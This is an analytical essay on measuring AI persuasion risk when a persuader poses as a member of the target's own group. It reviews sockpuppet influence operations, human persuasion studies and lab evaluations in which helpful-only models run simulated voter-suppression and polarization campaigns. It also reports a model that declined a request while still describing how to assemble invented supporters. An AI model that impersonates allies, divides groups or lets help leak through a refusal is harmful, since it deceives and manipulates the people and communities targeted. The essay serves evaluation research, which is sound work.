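# Measuring AI persuasion risk when the persuader poses as a member of the target's own side

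## What it means for a persuader to pose as an ally

Ally impersonation is a form of covert persuasion in which the persuader pretends to belong to the group it wants to influence. By the early nineteenth century, governments were already planting provocateurs, who joined groups under false pretences and urged them into rash or illegal acts. Language models make this kind of deception much easier, because one operator can now run many fake personas online. AI developers test how persuasive their models are, but mostly by measuring whether a model can convince people of a view they don't hold, which is often not a false ally's goal.

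Suppose a newcomer joins a protest group's online chat. The newcomer writes like everyone else, is angry about the same things, and after a few weeks starts saying that the group's moderate leaders have gone soft and should step down. Nobody in the chat has changed their mind about the cause. But if the group's opponents run the account, they may have hurt the group more than any argument against the cause would have.

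A similar case arose in Israel's 2026 election campaign. *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) describes an investigation by the watchdog group FakeReporter into more than 100 fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures. The accounts posed as ordinary Israelis, amplified the messages of the far-right party Otzma Yehudit, and attacked the leaders of other parties in the same political bloc. When one of those leaders, Bezalel Smotrich, campaigned on Jewish settlement in the Negev and Galilee, the accounts replied that voters weren't buying the bluff. FakeReporter links the network to the office of Otzma Yehudit's campaign manager. The case doesn't exactly match the imagined chat, because posing as an ordinary Israeli is a weaker claim than posing as one of Smotrich's own voters.

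A persuader tries to change what another person, the target, believes, feels or does. The persuader can be a human, a model, or a human posting what a model wrote. It doesn't need to have intentions in any deep sense. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, because it is hard to say whether a system intends anything. A person's in-group is the group they count as their own, and an out-group is one they see themselves as set apart from. Both depend on the occasion (the same voter may think as a party member in the morning and as an Israeli in the afternoon). A source cue is information about the speaker that affects how the target takes the message. A party label is the standard example, but a name, a profile photograph or a well-placed "we" can also be a source cue.

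### Three ways of seeming to be on someone's side

The simplest way to pose as an ally is to claim to belong to the target's side. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg that ran covert influence campaigns, invented "Luisa Haynes", an outspoken young Black activist on Twitter. According to *Race, Lies and Social Media*, she gained more than 50,000 followers in just over a year. Her account was a sockpuppet, an account with an invented identity that hides who runs it.

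A persuader can also imitate how the group talks, so that readers infer membership without being told. Christopher Anders of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told BuzzFeed News, in *Did Russia's Social Media Campaign To Discourage Black Voters Cost Clinton The Election?*, that the Russian accounts were "pretty sophisticated" in their use of current language, and gave the word "woke" as an example. These accounts also claimed membership explicitly, but the imitation could have worked without that claim.

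A persuader can agree with the target's opinions without claiming to belong to the target's group. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that learns a user doubts humans cause climate change, then shows that user less material contradicting the doubt. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to adjust its answers towards the user's view, whether or not that view is correct. A chatbot can do this while openly identifying itself as a chatbot, so agreement alone isn't ally impersonation, though it may well make the chatbot feel like an ally.

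El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rank the mechanisms of AI persuasion by how likely each is to do harm, though they say the ranking is inexact. The three ways of posing as an ally fall into different risk groups. Misrepresenting one's identity is a form of deception, which is in the highest-risk group. Mimicry, appeals to similarity and sycophancy come under "trust and rapport", which they rate as intermediate. Adapting to the target's views is a form of personalisation, which they rate lowest. A tester therefore learns rather little about false membership from an experiment on flattering agreement, even though both make the persuader look friendly.

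Their map treats peer pressure as not directly applicable to AI, because an AI system can't be a member of anyone's peer group. That is reasonable when the target knows the speaker is an AI, but it fits ally impersonation poorly. When an AI speaks through an invented human profile, what matters is whether the target takes it for a peer. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how coordinated AI agents could enter a community, pick up its slang and cultural cues, and fake a consensus inside it. Members would then feel peer pressure from agents that aren't their peers. Much of this is projection, as the paper acknowledges, but the separate abilities it relies on already exist.

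### What the persuader may be after

Most people take "persuasion" to mean conversion, or moving a target towards a position they did not hold. In October 2026, Ettinger's Hebrew-language *התחזו לחילונים באינטרנט* ("They posed as secular people online") reported on another FakeReporter investigation, into hundreds of fake accounts that created a false appearance of broad support for Noam, a small religious party. Few people would expect a secular voter to back Noam, which is presumably why the accounts posed as secular supporters. The party denies the allegations.

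Extremising influence, which may or may not be harmful, moves a target further in the direction they already lean, whether in position, in certainty or in the tactics they will accept. A possible example is a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that posted an AI-generated video of Israel's attack on Tehran's Evin Prison on 23 June 2025, while the bombing was under way, and urged Iranians to free the inmates (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1221*). Dawn reported that the campaigns aimed at Iran used avatars posing as Iranian citizens (*Investigation by Citizen Lab, Israeli press reveals use of fake avatars*). In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) judge that an Israeli government body, or a private contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. For Iranians who already opposed the government, the accounts proposed a far more dangerous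 way of acting on that view. The accounts presumably reached undecided Iranians too, so calling the operation "extremising" is an interpretation, not a measured result.

Divisive influence raises hostility or mistrust between groups or among members of the same group. In *The Gender Dimensions of Foreign Influence Operations*, Bradshaw and Henle (2021) coded 7,506 English-language tweets about feminism and women's rights and found both kinds. The tweets came from accounts that Twitter had attributed to state actors in Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Some of the Russian accounts set men against women. In one tweet, the writer spoke as a man and complained about what girls accuse "us" of. Such content made up only about 6% of what the Russian accounts posted on the subject, and Bradshaw and Henle conclude that theories about stirring up one group against another don't fully fit their findings.

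Russian accounts repeated feminists' own complaints that the feminist movement was too white, too liberal or too wealthy to speak for all women, and used them to undermine the sense of a common identity. More than 86% of the tweets making the racial and political versions of this criticism came from the Internet Research Agency or from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Some accounts posed as Black women who rejected white feminism, as Jezebel reported in *Russia Reportedly Used Social Media Bots to Derail Women's March*. Twitter's data don't show how many real people read these tweets, so Bradshaw and Henle can't say whether the effort worked.

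A persuader may also just want the target not to vote. In October 2016, an IRA Instagram account called "Woke Blacks" told its followers that they couldn't resort to the lesser of two devils and would be "better off without voting AT ALL". Mother Jones quoted the post from the US indictment of the IRA in *Russians Tried to Suppress Minority Turnout, Spread Lies About Voter Fraud* (2018). A follower could have taken this advice without changing their opinion of Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton.

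These aims overlap in practice. Bradshaw and Henle, for instance, treat splitting the feminist movement as a way of demobilising it, on the theory that people act together only once they feel they have something in common. An outsider also has to guess the aim from the posts, since the same complaint about a leader might be meant to harden a group, split it or wear it out.

### True arguments from a false speaker

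If real feminists had made the same criticisms, and some were fair, it isn't obvious what was wrong with posting them. The answer depends on what separates honest from dishonest persuasion.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and divides it by process. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It leaves the target free to reflect, and succeeds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes false beliefs. On this account, manipulation always harms the target's decision-making process, even when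 the resulting decision does them no harm.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that defining manipulation as "bypassing reason" excludes some manipulation, since peer pressure and charm don't always seem to bypass reason. The definition also includes innocent cases, such as people accepting each other's testimony without consciously reasoning about it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) draws a similar line between argument that can be openly questioned and "hidden persuasion", but leaves open how well the distinction will work in practice.

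Ally impersonation is one of the easier cases because the persuader says "I am one of you," knows this is false, and wants the target to believe it. That makes it deception by Akbulut and colleagues' definition, even if everything else in the message is accurate. The persuader's goals aren't transparent either.

Someone might object that an argument stands or falls by itself, so a target who weighs only the argument loses nothing by being wrong about the speaker. For a mathematical proof this seems right. It works much less well for the things that false allies talk about. When a supposed member says that the leaders have lost touch with people like her, her membership is most of the evidence. It tells the listener that at least one insider feels this way, that she has some experience to go on, and that she probably wants the group to do well. Trusting such a cue is a reasonable shortcut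 as long as membership really does go along with shared interests. The impersonator keeps the cue and removes the thing that made it worth trusting. (An anonymous account that makes no claim about who it is, and doesn't suggest one, is a different matter.)

Fact-checking is a poor defence against a persuader who poses as an ally, because each sentence may pass. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms instead check whether the speakers are authentic and independent of each other. Tests of models have a similar gap. Akbulut and colleagues searched their model's replies for eight manipulative cues, including maligning other groups and pressing people to conform, but not falsely claiming to belong to the target's group.

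### What a before-and-after test can register

The basic persuasion test is simple. Participants rate their support for some proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then assign them at random either to a treatment, such as a conversation with a model that argues for the proposal, or to a control group that has no such conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the proposal again. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the people who got the message and comparable people who didn't:

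effect = (average change in the treatment group) − (average change in the control group)

If the treatment group's average rating rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's rises from 40 to 45, the effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points. The control group is needed because ratings drift even without the treatment, for instance when people think harder about a question the second time. Random assignment makes the groups comparable because, with enough participants, it spreads stubborn people, well-informed people and everyone else about evenly between them.

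The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, which had 10,101 participants, the control group flipped over information cards that favoured one side, as the model did. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading, and the result would probably be larger if the control group had read nothing.

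A test like this suits conversion well, but it can fail for the other aims in several ways. The simplest is that opposite shifts cancel out in the average. If a divisive message pushes two camps from 30 and 70 to 10 and 90, the average stays at 50, so the measured effect is zero even though the distance between the camps has doubled. Extremising influence is also hard to measure because of a ceiling effect. A committed activist who starts at 98 can move only two more points, however much more certain or more willing to break the law they become. A question about the proposal also can't detect division within a group, because members can go on agreeing about the policy while they stop trusting each other.

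Akbulut and colleagues improve on the basic design in one of these respects. They count a "flip", in which someone who started on the other side of 50 from the model's goal crosses over, separately from a "strengthening", in which someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moves further in that direction, say from 60 to 90. The strengthening count measures whether the model pushed people towards more extreme opinions, but it records only a yes or no for each person, and it includes people who began at exactly 50 and so had no lean to strengthen. The participants were also talking to an AI model, not to someone who seemed to be on their own side.

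An opinion scale may be even worse at measuring whether a model can get people to act or to stay at home. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people that measured both attitudes and actions, including signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The models had sizable effects on action, but there was no evidence that these effects correlated with the effects on attitudes. The models were encouraging the actions reported, so the result doesn't show how well a model could talk people out of acting. It does make it risky to infer one kind of influence from another, and the gap between converting a stranger and splitting a movement from inside looks at least as wide as the gap between changing someone's opinion and getting them to sign a petition. A model with a poor conversion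 score might still be good at hardening a group, dividing it or persuading its members not to turn up, or it might be bad at all three, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

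## Persuasion evaluations with human participants

In most large tests of AI persuasion, paid participants talk to a chatbot that argues for one side of a political question. The tests differ in some ways that matter a lot for ally impersonation, such as whether participants know they are talking to an AI and how researchers treat those who already agree with its position. Researchers usually average those people in with everyone else or leave them out.

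### Averages over a mixed public

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It measured opinions, unlike the 2026 study of petitions and donations, which also has Kobi Hackenburg as first author. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with adults in the UK recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They count 76,977 participants, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once.

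The consent form said the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. Participants rated statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models for two to ten turns, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers chose in advance which position the model would argue for, so some participants heard arguments for something they already believed.

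Conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among participants who had disagreed at the start. For the combinations of AI model, prompt and training that a statistical model predicted would persuade best, the increases were 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed.

If people who disagreed moved by 15.2 points and the overall average was 9.4, then everyone else must have moved by less than 9.4 on average. If half the participants had disagreed, for example, the other half would have moved by about 3.6 points. People who already agreed may have moved less because the arguments didn't work on them, or because they started near the top of the scale and had little room to move (a ceiling effect), so we can't tell from these figures whether models are bad at pushing allies further.

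The researchers were aware of this problem and chose the ten issues in the first part of the study partly because public support for them was moderate, which leaves room for opinions to move both ways. This is a sensible way to measure conversion, but it makes the test less likely to cover the strongly held causes that a false ally would want to exploit.

Each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. One was to show that other people agreed with the position, especially people similar or important to the participant. Another was to share personal experiences. The most successful was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). Models that made more factual claims tended to persuade better, though they also got more of them wrong. In the most persuasive setups, 30%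 of the checkable claims were inaccurate.

This result seems to count against the idea that appeals to group identity are powerful. It is good evidence about what works for an acknowledged AI, but much weaker evidence about a speaker whom the target takes for a fellow member. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that psychological strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people see it as less empathic. Appeals to common membership should lose even more of their effect, because an acknowledged AI isn't a member of any group.

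The researchers also tested personalisation by giving some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and in later experiments their ideology and party as well. This made the models only about 0.4 points more persuasive. But a persuader can know which party someone supports without pretending to support it, so this result doesn't measure the effect of posing as a fellow supporter.

### A candidate's supporters and opponents

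Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbot persuasion with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalising psychedelics. The US election experiment had more than 2,000 participants, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The other samples were about 1,500 in Canada, 2,100 in Poland and 500 for the ballot measure, according to Scientific American. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

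Lin and colleagues considered allies more carefully than the other researchers did. They gave the chatbots different instructions for a candidate's supporters and opponents, and planned in advance to separate the two groups when analysing turnout. They measured participants' candidate preference on a scale from 0 to 100 and asked how likely they were to vote.

Preferences changed mostly among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Bailey and Torres report that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. People's stated likelihood of voting changed mostly among the candidate's supporters. The table gives these changes in points out of 100.

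| Chatbot argued for | Change among Harris supporters | Change among Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | +2.37 | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Trump | +0.41 (not significant) | +2.64 |

The gains look small, and at least half of the Trump supporters had already put their likelihood of voting at 100 before the conversation. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended about 4.0 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among those who started at 100, the gap was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding gaps were 5.2 and 0.5 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this pattern to a ceiling effect, though they split the sample this way only after seeing the data.

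The results from the other two countries are less consistent. In Poland, the chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters about 4.4 points more likely to vote, while the one for Karol Nawrocki had no significant effect on his. In Canada, neither candidate's chatbot significantly raised turnout among the candidate's supporters overall. But the researchers report that Mark Carney's less certain supporters became 5.4 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who started at 100 became 1.2 points less likely. Some of that may be persuasion, but it may also be regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time, and people who start at 100 can't go any higher.

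The US result matters here because a chatbot affected people who already agreed with it, and a test that measured only conversion would have missed most of that effect. Encouraging supporters to vote isn't sinister in itself.

In the US experiment, neither chatbot made the other candidate's supporters significantly less likely to vote. This is mildly reassuring about persuaders who openly support the other side, but less so about accounts like "Woke Blacks", which told its followers to stay at home while posing as one of them.

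### A chatbot that claimed to be a teacher

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, varied a chatbot's stated identity. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific. Some talked to Claude in the role of an AI assistant, and others talked to the same model in the role of Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, Texas. Both versions argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower rate that state colleges charge residents. A third group watched a three-minute video in which a real teacher argued for the policy, and a fourth watched an unrelated video.

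The false identity made no measurable difference. The chatbots raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with the unrelated video, and the estimated gap between Nicole and the chatbot that was open about being an AI was 0.00. The margin of error on that gap was about ±0.065, so Nicole may have been more or less persuasive, but probably not by much. Five weeks later, the chatbots' effect had fallen to 0.21 points, and the gap between the two was still not significant.

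I expect most participants saw Nicole as a stranger, so this result is weak evidence about whether posing as an ally helps a persuader. She falsely claimed to be human and to be a teacher. She may have seemed like one of their own to another teacher from Texas, but to a retired engineer in Ohio who wanted less immigration, she was someone from elsewhere with the opposite opinion. The experiment suggests that seeming human adds little by itself. If posing as an ally does make a persuader more effective, the effect probably comes from shared group membership, which Nicole didn't have with most participants.

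Chen and colleagues also measured the share of participants who expressed any support, coding "agree" and "strongly agree" as 1 and everything else as 0. The chatbots and the teacher's video each raised this share by about 16 percentage points. This measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't capture an ally becoming more committed, because someone who goes from "agree" to "strongly agree" scores 1 both times.

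A second experiment, with 5,267 people and a newer version of Claude, covered three issues and included a separate analysis of people who had opposed the chatbot's position beforehand. The table compares their results with those of the whole sample.

| Chatbot's position | Effect on everyone, five-point scale | Effect on opponents, five-point scale | Rise in supporters, everyone | Rise in supporters, opponents only |
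|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 0.43 | 0.51 | 12.5 points | 10.5 points |
| For transgender people's choice of restroom | 0.21 | 0.35 | 6.0 points | 7.1 points |
| For in-state tuition | 0.48 | 0.55 | 20.3 points | 16.9 points |

On the five-point scale, opponents moved further than the sample as a whole on every issue. But on two of the three issues, a smaller share of them became supporters, probably because a neutral participant needs to move only one step to become a supporter, while a strong opponent who moves two steps only reaches neutral. So even for conversion, the choice of measure affects who looks persuadable. The researchers did not publish the same breakdown for people who already agreed.

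They also looked at the cost of getting people to talk to a political chatbot, which experiments normally leave out. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. If those conversations were as persuasive as the ones in the survey, each persuaded voter would cost about $74. A persona that already belongs to a group chat can reach people without advertisements, although someone has to spend time making it credible.

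### Tests that leave allies out

The 2026 successor to that study, Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers recruited 19,145 people on Prolific for two experiments on immigration and the minimum wage. The speaker was always an AI chatbot, and they didn't vary its identity.

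In the first experiment, the chatbot argued for the same side with every participant and raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the chatbots and the human videos had done about equally well.

In the second experiment, participants had to choose a side beforehand, with no neutral option, and the chatbot always argued for the other side. The results below are in percentage points, grouped by starting opinion.

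| Model | Opponents of a policy, persuaded to support it | Supporters of a policy, persuaded to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

The left-hand figures are higher for every model, but this doesn't show that the models argue better for liberal policies. The two columns describe different people, and the opponents may have been easier to persuade.

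This design measures conversion cleanly because no participant already agrees with the chatbot. It therefore ranks models by how well they win over opponents. Chen and colleagues say it would be worth benchmarking the risk that models increase polarization.

Their analysis of 4,790 conversations may help explain why a friendly speaker might be more persuasive. Participants changed their opinions less in conversations where the chatbot did more to challenge or rebut them, and a persuader posing as an ally rarely needs to rebut its target. Participants changed their opinions more in conversations where the chatbot urged some concrete action. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way, since a chatbot has less to rebut when the participant is already starting to agree.

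*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* similarly measured movement away from people's starting positions and found shifts of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

### How a group can change while its average stays put

Suppose a test includes an ally who rates a proposal at 95 out of 100 and an opponent who rates it at 20. The ally's rating can rise by only 5 points, while the opponent's can rise by 80. A message that moves the ally four-fifths of the way to the top scores 4 points, and one that moves the opponent one-fifth of the way scores 16. The test therefore counts the second effect as four times the size of the first, even though the ally's rating has risen nearly as far as the scale allows.

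In a second example, every member of a group rates a proposal at 80. A message then moves half of them up to 95 and the other half down to 65. The average change is zero, even though the two halves are now 30 points apart. Everyone still supports the proposal, so a count of supporters wouldn't change either.

### What Google DeepMind counts as a strengthened belief

The test by Akbulut and colleagues deals with the first of these problems best among those covered here. Its nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with participants in the UK, the US and India. In the public policy studies people discussed a proposal, in the finance studies they divided money between two invented funds, and in the health studies they chose between two invented supplements. Participants talked to an AI chatbot whose goal the researchers kept hidden until the debriefing. One version of the model had the goal and an instruction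 not to deceive. Another also had instructions to use manipulative techniques.

The study's separate count of strengthened beliefs takes the ceiling into account. A belief counts as strengthened if the person moves at least halfway from where they started to the end of the scale. For someone who leans towards support, that means

(after − before) ÷ (100 − before) ≥ ½

Someone at 60 has to reach 80, while someone at 95 has to reach only 97.5. This adjusts for how far each person can still move up the scale. But near the top, a slightly careless movement of the slider can be mistaken for a hardened belief.

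The published counts and odds ratios work out to the following shares of participants, with the one-sided information cards as the control.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
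| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model's advantage over the cards was larger for reversing opinions than for strengthening them. In finance, it was about as large for both. The results therefore don't show a general rule that models struggle with people who already agree, although the finance task measured preferences between two invented funds, which few people would tie to their identity. In health, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

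Even this measure wouldn't detect the divided group in the second illustration. If the model argued for the proposal, the members who went from 80 to 95 would count as strengthened, while those who fell to 65 would count as not strengthened, the same as people who hadn't moved. The measure also covers only position, so it can't show whether someone has become more certain or more willing to accept violence.

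One of the eight manipulative cues, "othering and maligning", resembles divisive influence. The model sets up an in-group and an out-group and attributes bad qualities to the out-group. In the policy conversations, this cue was correlated with larger changes in belief, while appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller ones. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for multiple comparisons, so some may be due to chance. They also didn't measure whether participants came to dislike the group that the model maligned.

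The study also gives a reason to measure efficacy (how far a model's persuasion succeeds) separately from propensity (how often it resorts to manipulative techniques). Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but in the policy studies it made no significant difference to the outcomes, so counting such cues can't replace measuring the effects on participants.

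Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. They also didn't assess using a model to write material for influence campaigns, which is how many sockpuppet accounts would use one. Participants in India differed from those in the US and UK on most outcomes, so it would be risky to assume that results from the general public apply to a particular movement.

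### A forum where replies have to disagree

Another source of persuasion data is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view, so researchers have a large collection of real arguments and a record of which ones worked.

The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some aspect of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. People who agree with the poster can say so only in response to other comments. The data therefore consist mostly of opposition. A reply could challenge a view for being too mild, but ordinary encouragement from someone on the poster's side is mostly missing. Deltas also don't show whether a poster left the discussion angrier and more certain than before.

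OpenAI has used the forum to test several models, including o1 in 2024. The models wrote replies to posts, and human raters judged how persuasive these were compared with replies by real users. Chen and colleagues, in 2025, criticised OpenAI's assessment of o1 for relying mainly on such ratings, because how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how far it changes attitudes. For ally impersonation the ratings are even less useful. A stranger who rates a message from outside the group isn't its target, and may not react at all to a "we" that would work on a member. (Researchers from the University of Zurich later ran AI accounts on the live forum, where posters took them for people.)

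### What companies and regulators ask for

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities that the company commits to tracking in its models. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion, and OpenAI rated o1 medium risk in that category. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list, leaving biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It said it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. These measures may well stop some misuse, but they don't measure how persuasive a new model is before its release.

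Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could plausibly result. The definition isn't limited to one direction of belief change, so hardening a militant group's views could count. DeepMind tests for this with the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which study people one at a time.

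The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025 to complying with the Act, includes additional requirements for companies that make the most capable models. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess harmful manipulation as one of four named risks. The Code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions cases where people are unaware of the influence. A network of false allies fits that description quite well. But companies have a lot of freedom to choose their tests, so one could probably present a conversion test as its main evidence. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer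 tracks persuasion.

The table shows whether the tests cover each aim a false ally might have. "Partly" means that a test measured something relevant, but the speaker wasn't posing as a member of the target's group.

| Test | Speaker | Conversion | Extremising influence | Divisive influence | Discouraging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI, disclosed in the consent form | Yes | No, allies averaged in with others | No | No |
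| Lin and colleagues | AI, known to be persuading | Yes | Partly, through supporters' turnout | No | Partly, through opponents' turnout |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Open AI, or AI posing as a teacher | Yes | No separate result for allies | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | AI chatbot | Yes | No, second experiment excluded allies | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | AI with a hidden goal | Yes | Partly, through strengthened beliefs | Technique only, no measure of hostility | No |
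| OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test | AI text compared with human replies | Perceived persuasiveness only | No | No | No |

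## Evaluations with simulated people and simulated platforms

None of the human studies described so far measured whether a model could set people against each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a model that task on a mock social network where Claude also plays the users. Simulated people cost little, and nobody gets hurt when the manipulation works, so researchers can try things they could never try on volunteers. But language models don't always react as people do, and it's hard to know in advance where they will differ.

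### A campaign on a mock social network

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the abilities and risks of these models, describes the evaluation. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. (Their successors came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

The model has to run a social media campaign over several simulated weeks. It can open accounts, post on several mock platforms and track how the posts perform. The platforms sometimes ban its accounts or limit their activity, and the model has to recover.

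In the voter suppression scenario, the model tries to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion). In the domestic polarization scenario, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture. The two goals correspond to discouraging action and divisive influence, respectively. The card doesn't specify whether the fake accounts have to pose as members of the group they target, though that would be an obvious way to pursue either goal.

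Anthropic runs the test on a helpful-only model, a version trained without most of its refusals, to find out what the model could do. The model gets eight attempts at each of three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. The table gives the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
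|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 earned about 92% of the available points in the first scenario and 89% in the second. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model scored above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same evaluation.

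Anthropic uses the scores to judge two levels of risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing, much as a capable false ally would.

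The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model did so well that the test can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones (a ceiling effect). Because Claude played the users, the test also can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief over time.

Both reasons seem right to me, but the threshold is still hard to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that the helpful-only Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an operation by itself. Yet in the September table, Opus 5 is only 2.5 points behind Mythos 5.1 on polarization, though it is 6 points behind on voter suppression. The card's description of the test doesn't give the score at which the Tier 2 range begins. Perhaps a couple of points matter a lot near the top of this scale, or perhaps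 the voter suppression score made the difference.

### An earlier version, and what the released models do

Anthropic first tested whether models could run influence operations autonomously before it launched Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. That version had the same two scenarios but a different scoring system, with 70 success criteria per scenario. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary, gives the average share of the criteria that each helpful-only model met.

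| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Anthropic concluded at the time that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't manage a network of personas effectively without help. Anthropic changed the polarization test between the 42% and 89% results, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing and the rise doesn't show that ability doubled.

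The fully trained versions refused to take part in both the early test and the September one. These refusals matter for anyone who wants to misuse Claude through its normal interface, but they don't show what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Refusals can also be incomplete. In a separate test on elections, a simulated user kept rephrasing a request for a list of invented supporters. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but its replies described how someone could put such a list together, which Anthropic says could make the task easier. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about influence operations.

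### What a completed step shows about people

A point on Anthropic's scale shows that the model carried out some part of a campaign in the simulator, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone would believe the accounts.

The execution score measures whether a model can run a campaign, which is a condition for large-scale harm. It doesn't measure the model's propensity to run one, the campaign's efficacy, or how much harm would follow. A model that keeps forty personas active despite bans and has each of them post suitable messages on time could score near the maximum even if real readers scrolled past every post. A clumsy campaign with a low score might still do serious damage if a single post reached the right group on the right day.

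Using Claude to play the audience adds another problem, because the persuader and its targets come from the same family of models. They may judge the same kinds of writing to be sincere or convincing, which would make the campaign look more effective than it is. This similarity might also help the simulated users recognise machine-written posts that a person would think a neighbour wrote.

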